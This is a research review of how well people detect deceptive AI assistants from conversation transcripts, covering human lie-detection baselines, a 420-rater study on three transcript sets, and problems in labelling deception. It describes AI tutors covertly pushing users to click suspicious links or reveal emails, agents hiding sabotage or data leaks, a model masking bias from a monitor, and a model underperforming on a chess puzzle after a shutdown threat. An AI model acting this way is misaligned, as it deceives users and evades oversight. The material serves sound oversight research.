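# Can people detect deceptive AI assistants from conversation transcripts, and how should their accuracy be measured?

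## What a human baseline for detecting deception measures

A human baseline is a measure of how well people do a task, which researchers compare with the performance of AI systems or other methods. To measure how well people detect deception, researchers ask them to read transcripts of conversations between a user and an AI assistant and judge whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously in each one. The researchers already have a label for every transcript, deceptive or not, and they count how often the readers' judgements match it.

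The most direct use of a human baseline is to find out whether human review would catch a deceptive assistant. If people who know they are looking for deception still miss half of it, a safety plan that depends on someone reading the logs is weaker than it looks. The baseline can also be compared with the accuracy of AI judges, language models that read transcripts in place of people. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, note that AI overseers are often more effective than people and easier to scale, but may share blind spots with the systems they monitor and may be fooled by deceptive text. Keeping people in the process makes sense if they catch things the AI judge misses, and finding that out requires measuring people working alone.

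### Deception, error and flattery

A deceptive assistant tries to create a false belief in the user, or pursues an aim it hides. Suppose a user asks, "Can I change the battery in this laptop myself?" The assistant has access to the manual, which explains how to remove the battery by undoing four screws, but the shop that runs the assistant has told it to sell repairs. It replies, "I'm afraid not, the battery is glued in. Shall I book you a repair?" The answer contradicts the manual and serves an aim the user cannot see.

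An honest error leaves the user with a false belief that nothing in the system was aimed at producing. Suppose another assistant, with no manual and no sales instructions, gets the same question and replies, "I'm afraid not, the battery is glued in." That was true of an earlier laptop in the series, which the assistant's training text covered more fully. The user ends up with the same false belief as before, from an identical sentence about the battery.

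Flattery, which AI researchers usually call sycophancy, is praise or agreement based on what the user wants to hear rather than on the merits of the case. A user writes, "I got the old battery out with a bread knife. Pretty clever, no?" and the assistant answers, "Very clever! Most people would never have thought of that." This is a borderline case of deception, because the assistant has no hidden aim, such as selling a repair, but leaves the user with too high an opinion of his method. An assistant can also flatter in order to deceive. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success when advisers tried to talk people into an assigned answer. A reader who calls the bread-knife conversation suspicious has noticed a real problem, but a study that counts only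 concealed aims as deception will mark the reader wrong.

A lie and a mistake can consist of the same words, so researchers need information from outside the transcript to tell them apart. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a workable test for plain factual lies. The researchers asked the model each question five times in its ordinary role as a helpful assistant, with no incentive to lie, to find out what it consistently answered by default. They discarded the questions it got wrong. They then counted an answer as a lie if the model contradicted its default answer while playing another role. The test suits single claims with a known answer, but it can't identify deception by an assistant that makes only true statements while steering the user towards a dangerous link.

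Readers have no test that separates deception from error, and they are bad at guessing which one they are seeing. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants discussed five reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. For some participants, the researchers had the model argue for the wrong answer on each of the first four questions. Participants learned the correct answer after every conversation, so they could see whether the model had been right, and this group rated it as often wrong (5.6 on a seven-point scale). They rated accidental error (5.7) and deliberate instruction to mislead (5.9) almost equally as explanations. They had noticed the errors but could not tell what caused them. A baseline that asks only about "suspicious" behaviour will probably reflect some of that confusion.

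### The task and its four outcomes

In Xu and colleagues' version, a rater reads a conversation and answers yes or no to the question "Is the AI assistant's behavior suspicious?" The rater then sets a confidence slider between 0 ("Completely unsure") and 100 ("Completely certain"). The researchers removed the assistant's secret instructions and its written-out private reasoning, after finding that the reasoning made the task too easy. They also mixed in control transcripts, which are conversations labelled as free of deception. Without controls, a rater could get a perfect score by answering yes every time.

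Each answer therefore falls into one of four categories. The counts below are invented examples for a rater who reads 100 transcripts, 50 of them deceptive.

| | Rater says "suspicious" | Rater says "not suspicious" |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive transcript (50) | 30 hits | 20 misses |
| Control transcript (50) | 15 false alarms | 35 correct rejections |

The hit rate is the share of deceptive transcripts that the rater calls suspicious, here 30 of 50, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of controls that the rater calls suspicious, here 15 of 50, or 30%. Overall, the rater is right 65 times in 100. A second rater who flags 45 of the deceptive transcripts and 30 of the controls is also right 65 times in 100, but misses only 5 deceptive transcripts instead of 20 and makes twice as many false accusations. The single accuracy figure hides this difference, which would matter to anyone who had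 to act on the raters' reports. The confidence ratings show whether raters are right more often when they feel sure.

### How well people detect each other's lies

Psychologists have run experiments of this kind on human liars since the 1940s. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled the results of 206 reports covering 24,483 judges. In a typical study, about 40 people judged 16 statements, each made by a different stranger. The statements were a little under a minute long and usually on video with sound, and half of them were lies. The judges had no training and no aids such as a polygraph, and they had to decide on the spot.

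The judges were right 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy varied little across the 292 groups of judges who gave lie-or-truth verdicts. Fewer than one in seven groups averaged above 60%, and the highest average was 73%. As defined in the table above, the judges' hit rate was 47% and their false-alarm rate was 39%. Their sensitivity (d′), which measures how well someone separates lies from truths regardless of any bias towards one answer, averaged 0.24, where zero means no ability.

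Those rates also show a tendency to believe, which psychologists call truth bias: judges accepted about 56% of statements as true when only half were. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, the communication researcher Timothy Levine proposes that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, and that they usually do not even consider doubting it. He regards this habit as sensible because most people are honest most of the time and conversation would hardly work if everyone checked everything. However, it also means that people fail to detect the occasional liar.

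Truth bias has an arithmetical consequence. People who lean towards belief do better on truths than on lies, so their overall score depends on how many of each they see. Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, describes a model he developed with Hee Sun Park:

overall accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

Bond and DePaulo's figures imply that judges classify 54% of statements correctly when half are true and half are lies. Equally skilled judges would get 60% right if nine in ten statements were true.

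In one respect, though, laboratory scores probably overstate how well people catch lies in daily life, because asking judges whether a statement is honest puts them on guard. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) argues that without that prompt, people often don't think of deception, and real-time detection falls close to zero. A study that asks raters whether an AI assistant is suspicious gives them the same prompt.

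People detect lies poorly even when they are looking for them, partly because liars show few reliable signs of lying. *I Told You So!* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026) cites an earlier review of 158 supposed signs, which found that nearly three quarters had no relation to lying and that most of the rest were only weakly related to it. Levine's explanation for scores slightly above chance is that a few people are terrible liars who usually give themselves away, while most lie competently, and that looking honest has little to do with being honest.

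Researchers disagree about whether watching for the wrong signs makes people worse at detecting lies. Bogaard and colleagues asked participants about ten features of speech that do distinguish lies from truths, such as contradictions and missing detail, and as a group the participants recognised two. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, studied the signs that correlate with people's verdicts rather than the signs people name. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, read that work as showing that people mostly use valid signs and fail because the signs are weak. Both findings can be true if people are somewhat better at judging lies than at explaining how they judge them.

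Newer studies have not found unaided judges to be more accurate. Bogaard and colleagues gave 246 people true and invented accounts of bad experiences, as video, audio or text. Those who read transcripts correctly judged 58.8% of the true accounts and 39.5% of the invented ones, an average of 49%, and accuracy did not differ significantly between formats. Live questioning seems to help only a little. Hazra and Majumder (2023), in *To Tell The Truth*, studied a 1950s television game in which four judges questioned three contestants, two of them impostors. The judges picked the genuine one 41.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

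More systematic methods are more accurate. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people reach around 70% accuracy when they score statements against evidence-based checklists or use interviewing techniques designed to expose lies. Pfründer and colleagues cite an average of 74.4% for machine-learning classifiers trained on labelled statements. So the wording of human lies contains clues that ordinary readers use poorly.

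### Why 54% may not hold for AI assistants

People who read a transcript of an AI assistant have no face or voice to judge, but evidence from human liars suggests this should matter little. Bond and DePaulo found no significant difference in accuracy between people who read transcripts and people who could hear the speaker, and people who watched silent video did worst.

A bigger difference is in the prose. Much verbal lie detection rests on the idea that a memory of a real event carries sensory and contextual detail that an invented event lacks. An assistant explaining a tax rule is not remembering an event, whether its answer is true or false, so there is little reason to expect its false answers to be less detailed than its true ones, and both are equally fluent. When Jones and colleagues had GPT-4.5 argue against participants' initial answers, it persuaded them 82% of the time with false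 claims and 76% with true ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Across their four experiments, true claims had an advantage only among people who were already very confident of their own answer.

Pfründer and colleagues found something similar when they asked people and a language model, Llama 3.3, to reword statements to fool a trained lie classifier. The model got 90.6% of the lies past the classifier, compared with 52.7% for the people. The result suggests that the cues that reveal human lies can disappear when a model does the writing, although human readers may judge the text differently than a classifier does.

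AI transcripts may also lack the few terrible liars Levine describes, since a set of transcripts can come from a handful of models that all write in much the same polished way. Hartwig and Bond also found that people strongly associate deception with an impression of incompetence (a correlation of .59), and a fluent assistant seldom seems incompetent.

It is less clear whether the tendency to believe carries over to AI. In *Automated Trust*, Levine (2026) extends his theory to AI and expects people to be vulnerable in the same way, not asking whether what they read is true unless something prompts them to. However, in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with chatbots, 31 participants said they distrusted chatbots by default, 19 said they trusted them, and 149 did not raise the matter. People's behavior may also differ from what they say. In one of Jones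 and colleagues' experiments, participants relied on language-model advisers 83% of the time and on human advisers 65% of the time.

Transcript readers can have an advantage over judges in the classic experiments, who hear a minute of talk about something they cannot check. Levine points out that outside the laboratory, most lies come to light afterwards through evidence or a confession. A long transcript can contain that kind of evidence, such as a source document that contradicts the assistant's summary of it, or a payment nobody requested. A careful reader of such a conversation could do far better than 54%, but a reader has much less evidence to use when the assistant makes a plausible false claim about an unfamiliar subject. Accuracy on AI transcripts varies widely. Using the majority vote of their raters, Xu and colleagues recorded 42% on one collection and 83% on another.

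## A study in which 420 raters judged AI transcripts

Both of those scores come from one study, in which a single pool of raters answered the same question about every transcript. Xu and colleagues wanted to find out whether people and an AI model together judge better than either alone, so they first had to measure people working without AI suggestions. They put together 1,886 test items with known answers. Of these, 306 were transcripts of AI assistants, drawn from three collections, and the rest were questions on science, general knowledge, logic or a long reading passage.

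In Hidden Agenda (100 transcripts), a person asks an AI tutor about a topic that interests them. The tutor has secret instructions to get the person to do something unsafe: click a suspicious link, find and hand over a researcher's email address, or run unreadable code in their web browser. In Web of Lies (100 transcripts), a person answers factual questions, discusses them with an assistant and then answers them again. Some assistants are honest, while others have instructions to defend wrong answers. In SHADE-Arena (106 transcripts), AI agents carry out tasks rather than just converse, and they have a concealed second task.

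Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, developed the Hidden Agenda and Web of Lies tests, in which the users were real people. Xu and colleagues got the transcripts privately from each test's creators. Neither of the similarly named works in their reference list, a set of conspiracy-theory tweets and an experiment on social networks, was a source of the transcripts.

About two-thirds of the transcripts in each collection are deceptive, and the rest are controls. Xu and colleagues classified transcripts as deceptive mainly by whether the deception had worked. They looked for collections on which they expected both people and AI models to score below about 85%, so deception that almost everyone would spot was unlikely to be included.

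### The raters and their task

Xu and colleagues recruited 424 people through Prolific, a company that finds paid participants for online studies. All of them were what the company calls AI taskers. According to Prolific's *AI taskers*, people join this group by passing a two-part test that simulates real AI studies. Xu and colleagues recruited only from the "fact checkers" in this group. Prolific's *Participants skilled at AI tasks* says the fact-checking test measures how accurately people detect errors and how precisely they can locate them in long texts.

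The participants were lay raters in the sense that they were not recruited for expertise in any subject. But they had already shown that they could find mistakes in text, so a random sample of the public might well do worse. They also had to be adults, speak fluent English, use a desktop or laptop computer and have an approval rate of at least 80% on earlier Prolific work. People in Italy and Germany could not take part because some links in the tasks did not open there.

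Raters worked between November 2025 and February 2026 and earned £15 an hour. The researchers included attention checks, which were simple questions and instructions that anyone reading the screen would get right. Four people failed them, leaving 420 raters. On average, a rater completed 18 items in 53 minutes, and each item received three to five answers.

Each transcript came with short instructions, the yes-or-no question about suspicious behaviour and the confidence slider. The items came in random order, so a rater might go from a chemistry problem to a conversation with a tutor and then to a logic puzzle. After ten minutes, a red border appeared around the answer box as a nudge to move on. Raters had one hour for up to 17 questions, or about three and a half minutes per question if they answered all 17.

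Raters could search the web and use AI tools, as long as they did not rely exclusively on AI for an answer. The researchers disabled copy and paste, which made it tedious to give a chatbot a long transcript, but chatbots may still have influenced some of the "human" answers. Searching probably helped most with Web of Lies, where raters could look up the assistant's claims if they doubted them. It would help less with judging an agent's work, where most of the evidence is in the transcript.

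Few raters can have had much practice at spotting deception. Transcripts made up 306 of the 1,886 items, or 16%. If the researchers spread the items evenly, each rater saw about three transcripts (16% of 18 items), roughly one from each collection. Using the limit of 17 questions gives nearly the same answer.

Each rater judged three transcripts, which is far too few to show whether a particular person is good at the task. Someone guessing has a one-in-eight chance of getting all three right, so if all 420 raters had guessed, about 52 would have had perfect records. We therefore can't tell from the study whether a few raters were excellent detectors, or how much a rater would improve after reading a hundred transcripts. But because each person judged so few, a handful of careless or gifted raters can't have changed the results much.

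### How often they were right

Xu and colleagues used 40% of the items to tune their methods for combining human and AI answers, and reported accuracy on the other 60%. The results for the transcripts were as follows.

| Collection | Transcripts in the test part | Individual answers correct | Majority votes correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | 60 | 77.8% | 83.3% |
| Web of Lies | 60 | 73.3% | 73.3% |
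| SHADE-Arena | 64 | 43.8% | 42.2% |

The majority vote was most accurate on Hidden Agenda, where its 83.3% was the highest score on any of the eight collections in the results, including the ordinary questions. On SHADE-Arena, the majority was right about 27 of 64 transcripts, while random guessing would get 32 right on average. Guessing would get 27 or fewer right about one time in eight, so the result doesn't establish that the raters were worse than chance, but it gives no sign that they were better. They did slightly better on graduate-level science questions with four options (44.3%), although the correct option always came first, which may have helped.

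These figures are less precise than the number of raters suggests, because each one depends on only about 60 transcripts. The 95% confidence intervals for the majority vote are roughly 72% to 91% on Hidden Agenda, 61% to 83% on Web of Lies and 31% to 54% on SHADE-Arena. Chance could easily explain the difference between Hidden Agenda and Web of Lies, but not the gap between either of them and SHADE-Arena. Xu and colleagues could have narrowed these intervals by scoring the raters' own answers on all 306 transcripts, since only the methods for combining answers needed tuning and therefore held-out transcripts.

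The scores are not directly comparable with the 54% accuracy that people average when judging whether other people are lying, because two-thirds of these transcripts were deceptive, compared with half of the statements in the human studies.

The majority votes also contain a clue about how the raters went wrong. Voting improves accuracy when people are right more often than not and make their mistakes on different items, because two correct raters then outvote the one who slipped. Suppose three raters each have a 73.3% chance of being right about any Web of Lies transcript, independently of each other. The chance that at least two of them are right is

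0.733³ + 3 × 0.733² × 0.267 ≈ 0.82

The actual majority was right only 73.3% of the time, no better than one person alone. So the raters must have tended to fail on the same transcripts, and adding more people from the same pool would probably not have helped much. On Hidden Agenda, the same calculation predicts 87%, and the majority reached 83.3%, so voting produced most of the expected gain. On SHADE-Arena, voting couldn't help because individuals were right less than half the time.

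### Misses and false alarms

Xu and colleagues don't report hit rates or false-alarm rates for any of the three collections. The 42% on SHADE-Arena could therefore mean that raters missed most of the concealed tasks, or that they noticed many of them but also accused most of the innocent agents.

If the test part has the same mix as the full collection, about 38 of its 60 Hidden Agenda transcripts are deceptive. The raters' majority judgment was wrong on ten transcripts. Even if all ten were missed deceptions, the raters caught about 28 of the 38, a hit rate of about 74%. That is respectable, since the original user did what the tutor wanted in every one of those deceptive conversations, though nobody had warned those users.

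For SHADE-Arena, the results instead give an upper limit on the hit rate. About 43 of the 64 test transcripts are deceptive, and the majority verdict was right on only 27 of the 64. Its hit rate was therefore at most about 63%, and it could have reached that only by accusing every innocent agent as well.

Some evidence suggests that the raters missed deception more often than they wrongly reported it. In a separate part of the study, new raters saw an AI model's two suggested answers before giving their own. This changed the majority answer from wrong to right on six of the deception transcripts. All six were deceptive, so most unaided raters had missed the deception in each. Six transcripts are limited evidence, particularly because the researchers tried this only on items where the model's confidence was low.

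### What people caught and what they missed

To see what kinds of deception people were good at detecting, Xu and colleagues read the transcripts on which the human majority and an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, gave different answers. In Hidden Agenda, the errors made by people and the model barely overlapped. People caught social manipulation that the model missed, such as the tutor steering the conversation towards getting a researcher's email address. But they missed technical threats that the model caught, such as a suspicious link that the tutor passed off as an educational resource.

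This division makes sense. A request for a third person's contact details seems odd in a lesson on any subject, and most people have met someone who was too interested in such details. A link to further reading is what a tutor would send, so a rater has to examine the address and know what a bad one looks like to see anything wrong.

On SHADE-Arena, people noticed behaviour that resembled everyday fraud or misconduct, including manipulation of social media and emails with inappropriate content. They missed sabotage inside routine operations, such as an agent that allocated the wrong amounts. A wrong amount doesn't look suspicious by itself, so to catch it a rater has to compare each step with the instructions. Raters had an hour for up to 17 questions and would have had to hurry through such a check.

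In Web of Lies, people tended to catch lies about well-known facts. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, uses those findings to set rules for which items to give to people. According to these rules, people without the relevant background often fail on recent celebrity news, obscure pop culture and the outcomes of contested court cases, even with internet access.

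These patterns are plausible, but they rest on few cases. The published accuracies imply that people and the model disagreed on only 13 of the 60 Hidden Agenda test transcripts, with people right on seven of them. On SHADE-Arena, they disagreed on 38 of 64, with people right on 14. Both were wrong on another 13 SHADE-Arena transcripts, which a comparison of disagreements leaves out. Such a comparison shows only where people differ from one particular model, rather than what people can and can't detect in general. The researchers also looked for patterns after they knew who had judged each transcript correctly, and it is easy to find a pattern that way in a small sample.

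Later work only partly supports these patterns. Shi and colleagues compared human answers with those of a different model, Qwen 3.5 9B, and found the same contrast. Among the transcripts that only the people or only the model judged correctly, people were right about four in which the assistant sought a researcher's email address, and the model was right about 13 with suspicious links or code. However, Shi and colleagues did not gather new ratings for Hidden Agenda, so they probably compared the original raters' answers with the new model's.

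Shi and colleagues also tested whether the patterns could help decide who should judge each item. A language model read the item and applied the written rules to assign it to a person or an AI model. Across eight collections, this did no better than leaving everything to the AI. On SHADE-Arena it gained 0.9 percentage points, which could be chance, and they concluded that the earlier patterns did not seem to carry over to their new set of tasks. The test was not very sensitive for SHADE-Arena, because the rules sent agent transcripts to the AI unless the suspicious behaviour was plainly social.

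### A second group of raters on SHADE-Arena

The low SHADE-Arena score did not fully repeat either. In July and August 2026, Shi and colleagues collected new answers from 68 unassisted raters, again from Prolific's AI taskers, on 106 SHADE-Arena transcripts. Individual answers were right 56.0% of the time, compared with 43.8% in the earlier study. Votes among three raters were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 42.2% earlier.

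Several changes between the two studies could have contributed to the difference in results. Both used the same number of transcripts, but the researchers do not say that they are the same transcripts. The new raters worked on a different website and reported their confidence on a five-point scale instead of a slider. They also gave nearly five SHADE-Arena answers each on average, compared with about one for the earlier raters, so they had a little more opportunity to learn what such transcripts look like. Chance may also account for part of the difference, since the 95% range for the new majority vote is 51% to 71%, which slightly overlaps the earlier range.

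The new figures make it unlikely that people are systematically worse than chance at judging these agents. The figures are still well below the scores on Hidden Agenda, and the range for individual answers (45% to 66%) still includes 50%. Some of the raters' apparent mistakes may have been correct judgments. On one SHADE-Arena transcript, raters seemed to be wrong when they agreed with an AI model's verdict of "suspicious", but Shi and colleagues reread the transcript and found that the agent had leaked the data, as the model described.

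## Building transcripts with trustworthy labels

Even a perfect rater can't get a perfect score if some transcripts are mislabeled, as that SHADE-Arena transcript seems to have been. Anyone who builds a set of transcripts therefore needs a defensible rule for calling one deceptive. Researchers have based such rules on the assistant's instructions, its behavior, its effect on the user, or a contradiction between what it says under pressure and what it says when asked neutrally.

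### What each kind of evidence misses

A conversation's label can depend heavily on the rule used, as with the laptop shop's assistant, which was secretly told to sell repairs for a battery held in by four screws. The table gives the label each rule would produce for five invented conversations.

| What happens | Instruction | Conduct | Effect on user | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant says the battery is glued in, and the user books a repair | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive |
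| It says the same, but the user checks the manual and isn't fooled | Deceptive | Deceptive | Honest | Deceptive |
| It ignores its instructions and explains the four screws | Deceptive | Honest | Honest | Honest |
| It says only that amateurs sometimes damage laptops, which is true, and the user books a repair | Deceptive | Deceptive if omissions count | Deceptive | Honest |
| An assistant with no sales instructions says by mistake that the battery is glued in, and the user believes it | Honest | Deceptive if every false claim counts | Deceptive | Honest |

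Labelling by instruction is the easiest method, because researchers already know which assistants they told to deceive. But models don't always follow instructions, and they sometimes deceive without being told to. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) put questions to three language models and had a fourth model judge the responses, with access to the written reasoning. Some questions came from MASK, a standard test that pressures models to contradict facts they know. When the instructions asked for a plainly stated false answer, the judge classified between 67% and 82% of responses as deceptive, depending on the model. Other questions came from DeceptionBench, a set of scenarios with conflicting motives. There the judge classified between 11% and 57% of responses as deceptive even though the instructions asked for a correct answer. The judge made some mistakes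 but agreed well with human annotators, so labels based on instructions alone would often have been wrong, marking some non-deceptive responses as deceptive and missing some deceptive ones.

Labelling by conduct means comparing what the assistant said and did with the facts available to it. Deciding what counts as deception is difficult because, as Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *DECOR*, a response can mislead through omission, a change of subject or vague wording while every statement in it is true. In one of their examples, a model promoting a college didn't mention that the college had no elite partnerships, and talked about mentoring to draw attention away from low enrolment. Trained people can apply a broad definition consistently. In that study, two specialists in AI deception independently labelled 600 responses, and their agreement on Cohen's kappa was 0.84, where 0 is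 the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

A definition of deception needs a further condition to exclude honest errors. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a test of deception in software development, counts a response as "active" deception only if the model recognised that the task was impossible or its constraints conflicted, and still gave a misleading final answer. This rule would exclude the assistant that made a mistake about the battery. To apply it, labellers need evidence of what the model recognised, which is often available only in its reasoning.

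A rule based on the user ignores all this and asks whether the conversation left someone with false beliefs. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, call their version belief misalignment:

belief misalignment = (distance from the truth afterwards − distance from the truth beforehand) ÷ number of messages from the speaker

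Suppose a house has no garage, but a buyer first thinks there is a 50% chance that it has one. After four messages from the seller, the buyer thinks the chance is 90%. The distance between the buyer's estimate and the truth has grown from 0.5 to 0.9. Dividing that increase by the number of messages gives a score of 0.4 ÷ 4 = 0.1.

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 20 people to rate how deceptive 60 dialogues were. The ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with belief misalignment, 0.67 with a count of deceptive statements and 0.61 with a count of false ones. Harm to the listener's beliefs therefore seems close to what people mean by deception, although 60 dialogues are too few to settle the size of the difference, and the "listener" was a language model. A drawback of labelling by belief misalignment is that the label depends on the listener, so a lie would be labelled honest if the user was too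 sceptical to believe it.

A builder who keeps the full records can record separately, for each transcript, what the assistant's instructions were, whether it tried to deceive and whether it succeeded, rather than choosing a single rule. Anyone can then work out how often raters catch failed attempts, or how often they accuse an assistant that disobeyed a bad instruction.

### The labels behind the three transcript sets

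Xu and colleagues labeled the transcripts in two of their three collections by their effect on the user. A Hidden Agenda transcript counted as deceptive if the user clicked the link, ran the code or supplied the email address. A Web of Lies transcript counted as deceptive if the user had talked to a dishonest assistant and then abandoned a correct answer or lost more than 20 percent of their confidence in it.

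Neither collection includes failed deceptions. If a tutor pressed for a researcher's email address and the user refused, the transcript counted as neither deceptive nor a control, and no rater saw it. Web of Lies also leaves out dishonest assistants whose users were wrong from the start, since those users had no correct answer to be talked out of. Yet a company reviewing its logs would want to find a tutor that kept trying to deceive users, even if it hadn't succeeded yet.

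It is hard to say whether this selection made the raters' task easier or harder. Deceptions that worked on one person are probably more convincing than average. The selection also removed many users who asked questions like "Why do you need her email?", which give raters a strong hint. But in Hidden Agenda it guaranteed that every deceptive conversation reached the unsafe act, which may have made the deception easier to spot.

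Cai and colleagues instead counted failed deceptions as deceptive in their 47 simulated conversations about matters such as fraud and product promotion. Simple AI judges did worse than guessing. One gave a deceptive conversation a higher suspicion score than an honest one only 30% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Cai and colleagues attribute this to such judges being unable to follow deception spread over many turns. That would explain a score near 50%, but at 30% the judge tended to rate honest conversations as more suspicious than deceptive ones. A dataset builder who sees such a result should recheck the labels before concluding that the judges are at fault.

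The Hidden Agenda controls have a different weakness, because a language model wrote the user's messages after the opening. Xu and colleagues kept the first three turns of real conversations, before any deception had occurred, and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, write both sides of the remaining 7 to 12 exchanges. The controls therefore match the deceptive transcripts in length and structure.

Real people make typing errors, lose interest and answer "ok", while a simulated user is more likely to write complete, polite paragraphs. A rater who noticed this difference could separate many of the controls from the deceptive transcripts without evaluating the tutor. The procedure also didn't ensure that the controls contained harmless links or code, so the presence of a link may have been enough to identify a deceptive transcript. Raters did best on this collection, and some of their success may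 be due to how it was built. The AI model in the study had the same cues available, so they may have raised its score too.

The Web of Lies controls are more natural because they are real conversations with honest assistants. But Xu and colleagues picked them at random and chose the deceptive conversations for their effect on users. If users who change their minds tend to say so, their concessions could reveal which transcripts are deceptive. Conversations in which an honest assistant talked someone out of a wrong answer would have been a closer match.

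In SHADE-Arena, Xu and colleagues labelled transcripts by the agent's conduct instead. They counted a transcript as deceptive if the agent completed both its main task, such as organising emails or booking travel, and its concealed side task, such as leaking information. If the agent completed only the main task, the transcript was a control. Both kinds of transcript came from the same set of attack runs, so the agents in the controls had presumably received secret instructions too.

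An agent could leave the side task unfinished because it never tried, gave up, or tried and failed. An agent that searched for confidential files, attached them to an email and mistyped the address would count as a control. A rater who correctly called it suspicious would be marked wrong under that label.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 14 of the 35 controls showed a visible attempt. A perfect judge of behaviour would call all 71 deceptive transcripts suspicious, along with those 14 controls, and would clear the other 21. The judge would get

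71 + 21 = 92 of 106 right, or 87%

and would appear to have a false-alarm rate of 40% without having accused a single innocent agent. Even so, mislabelling on this scale could not account for the whole of the raters' low score. It would affect 13% of the transcripts, so if raters had lost a mark on every one of them, correcting the labels would raise the majority's 42% to about 55%.

Labeling runs by completion can also produce the reverse error, when an agent carries out the side task by accident. Xu and colleagues excluded a task about election tampering because its creators warned that an agent could achieve the hidden aim through incompetence alone. The team did not use the suspicion scores that a monitoring model had already assigned to each run, though reading the controls with high scores would be a quick way to look for failed attempts.

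### Whether anyone can label strategic deception

In all three collections, the deceptive assistants were following instructions. A more worrying possibility is an AI system that misleads its developers in pursuit of goals they never intended. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind call this strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (November 2025), they argued that nobody has examples of it that they can label with confidence. Without such examples, nobody can test whether a detector would catch strategic deception.

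The label is hard to assign because it requires a judgement about what a model believes and wants. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with animals. A stick insect fools predators by its shape alone. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out and plays, may have learned only that whining opens the door. A poker player who bluffs acts on a guess about what an opponent will think, and only the bluff is strategic. The dog's owner could test for habit by looking openly sceptical. If the dog goes on whining regardless, it is probably acting from habit.

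It can also be hard to tell whether a model intends to deceive. In an earlier experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have planned to conceal its reasons, or training may have given it a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely, but say that it would take further investigation to tell.

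Roleplay makes labelling harder still, because a false statement made in character may be fiction rather than a lie. One MASK scenario casts the model as a Secret Service agent who must answer the President's questions after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, assured the President that the documents were safe, but it also narrated its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. Smith and colleagues asked several models whether prompts of this kind were likely to occur in real use. All but one rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications, though Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question itself may have suggested the idea of fiction to the models.

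In another scenario, the user says a correct answer will help build a biological weapon and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A rule that compared the letter with the answer key would label this response a lie, even though the model had told the user what it was doing.

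A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, it kept to that identity under most questioning. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. The researchers infer that the plain statement probably changed the model's belief about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was a sincere mistake. A labeller who assumed that Gemini still believed it was Gemini would have labelled the claim as deception.

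Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems and find each useful but incomplete. Researchers could look for statements the model knows to be false, regardless of intent, but they would still have to establish what it knows, and fiction would still be a problem. They could also rely on the model's written reasoning, which is often explicit in current systems. However, they would then label any deception missing from that reasoning as honest, and more capable models may learn to keep their plans out of the text.

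Researchers can train a model to hold a chosen belief so that they know when it lies, but this training sometimes fails, and checking whether it worked again requires them to determine what the model believes. Misconduct that arises without prompting, such as agents cheating on their tasks, provides firmer evidence because a model's actions can contradict what it says. However, this evidence also has more alternative explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in such settings at all. A detector built on simple lies might work on strategic ones, but confirming that would require known examples of strategic lies, which researchers lack.

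How much this argument matters depends on what the human baseline is for. If the question is whether readers notice a tutor that steers people towards dangerous links, it makes no difference whether the tutor was planning, reacting or obeying, because real people clicked. The argument is much stronger if someone cites the same score as evidence that people would catch a model hiding its own goals. Such a model could choose when to deceive and adapt to whoever was reading, and deception on instruction is little evidence of how easily readers would notice that.

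### Labels from contradictions

A later study labelled possible lies without settling whether the models intended to deceive. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) asked models a question neutrally, then asked it again under pressure, such as a threat or a role to play. If the answers conflicted, the response became a candidate lie. OpenAI's GPT-5 then reviewed the case using the correct answer and other background information, with instructions to judge the content and not infer intent.

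One model, for example, found the winning move in a chess puzzle under a neutral prompt. After a warning that it would be shut down if it played too well, it chose a different move and stood by it when asked to reconsider. The first conversation provides evidence, missing from the second, that the model could solve the puzzle. Hopkins and colleagues repeated such comparisons across 12 settings and eight families of models, collecting about 200,000 labelled examples.

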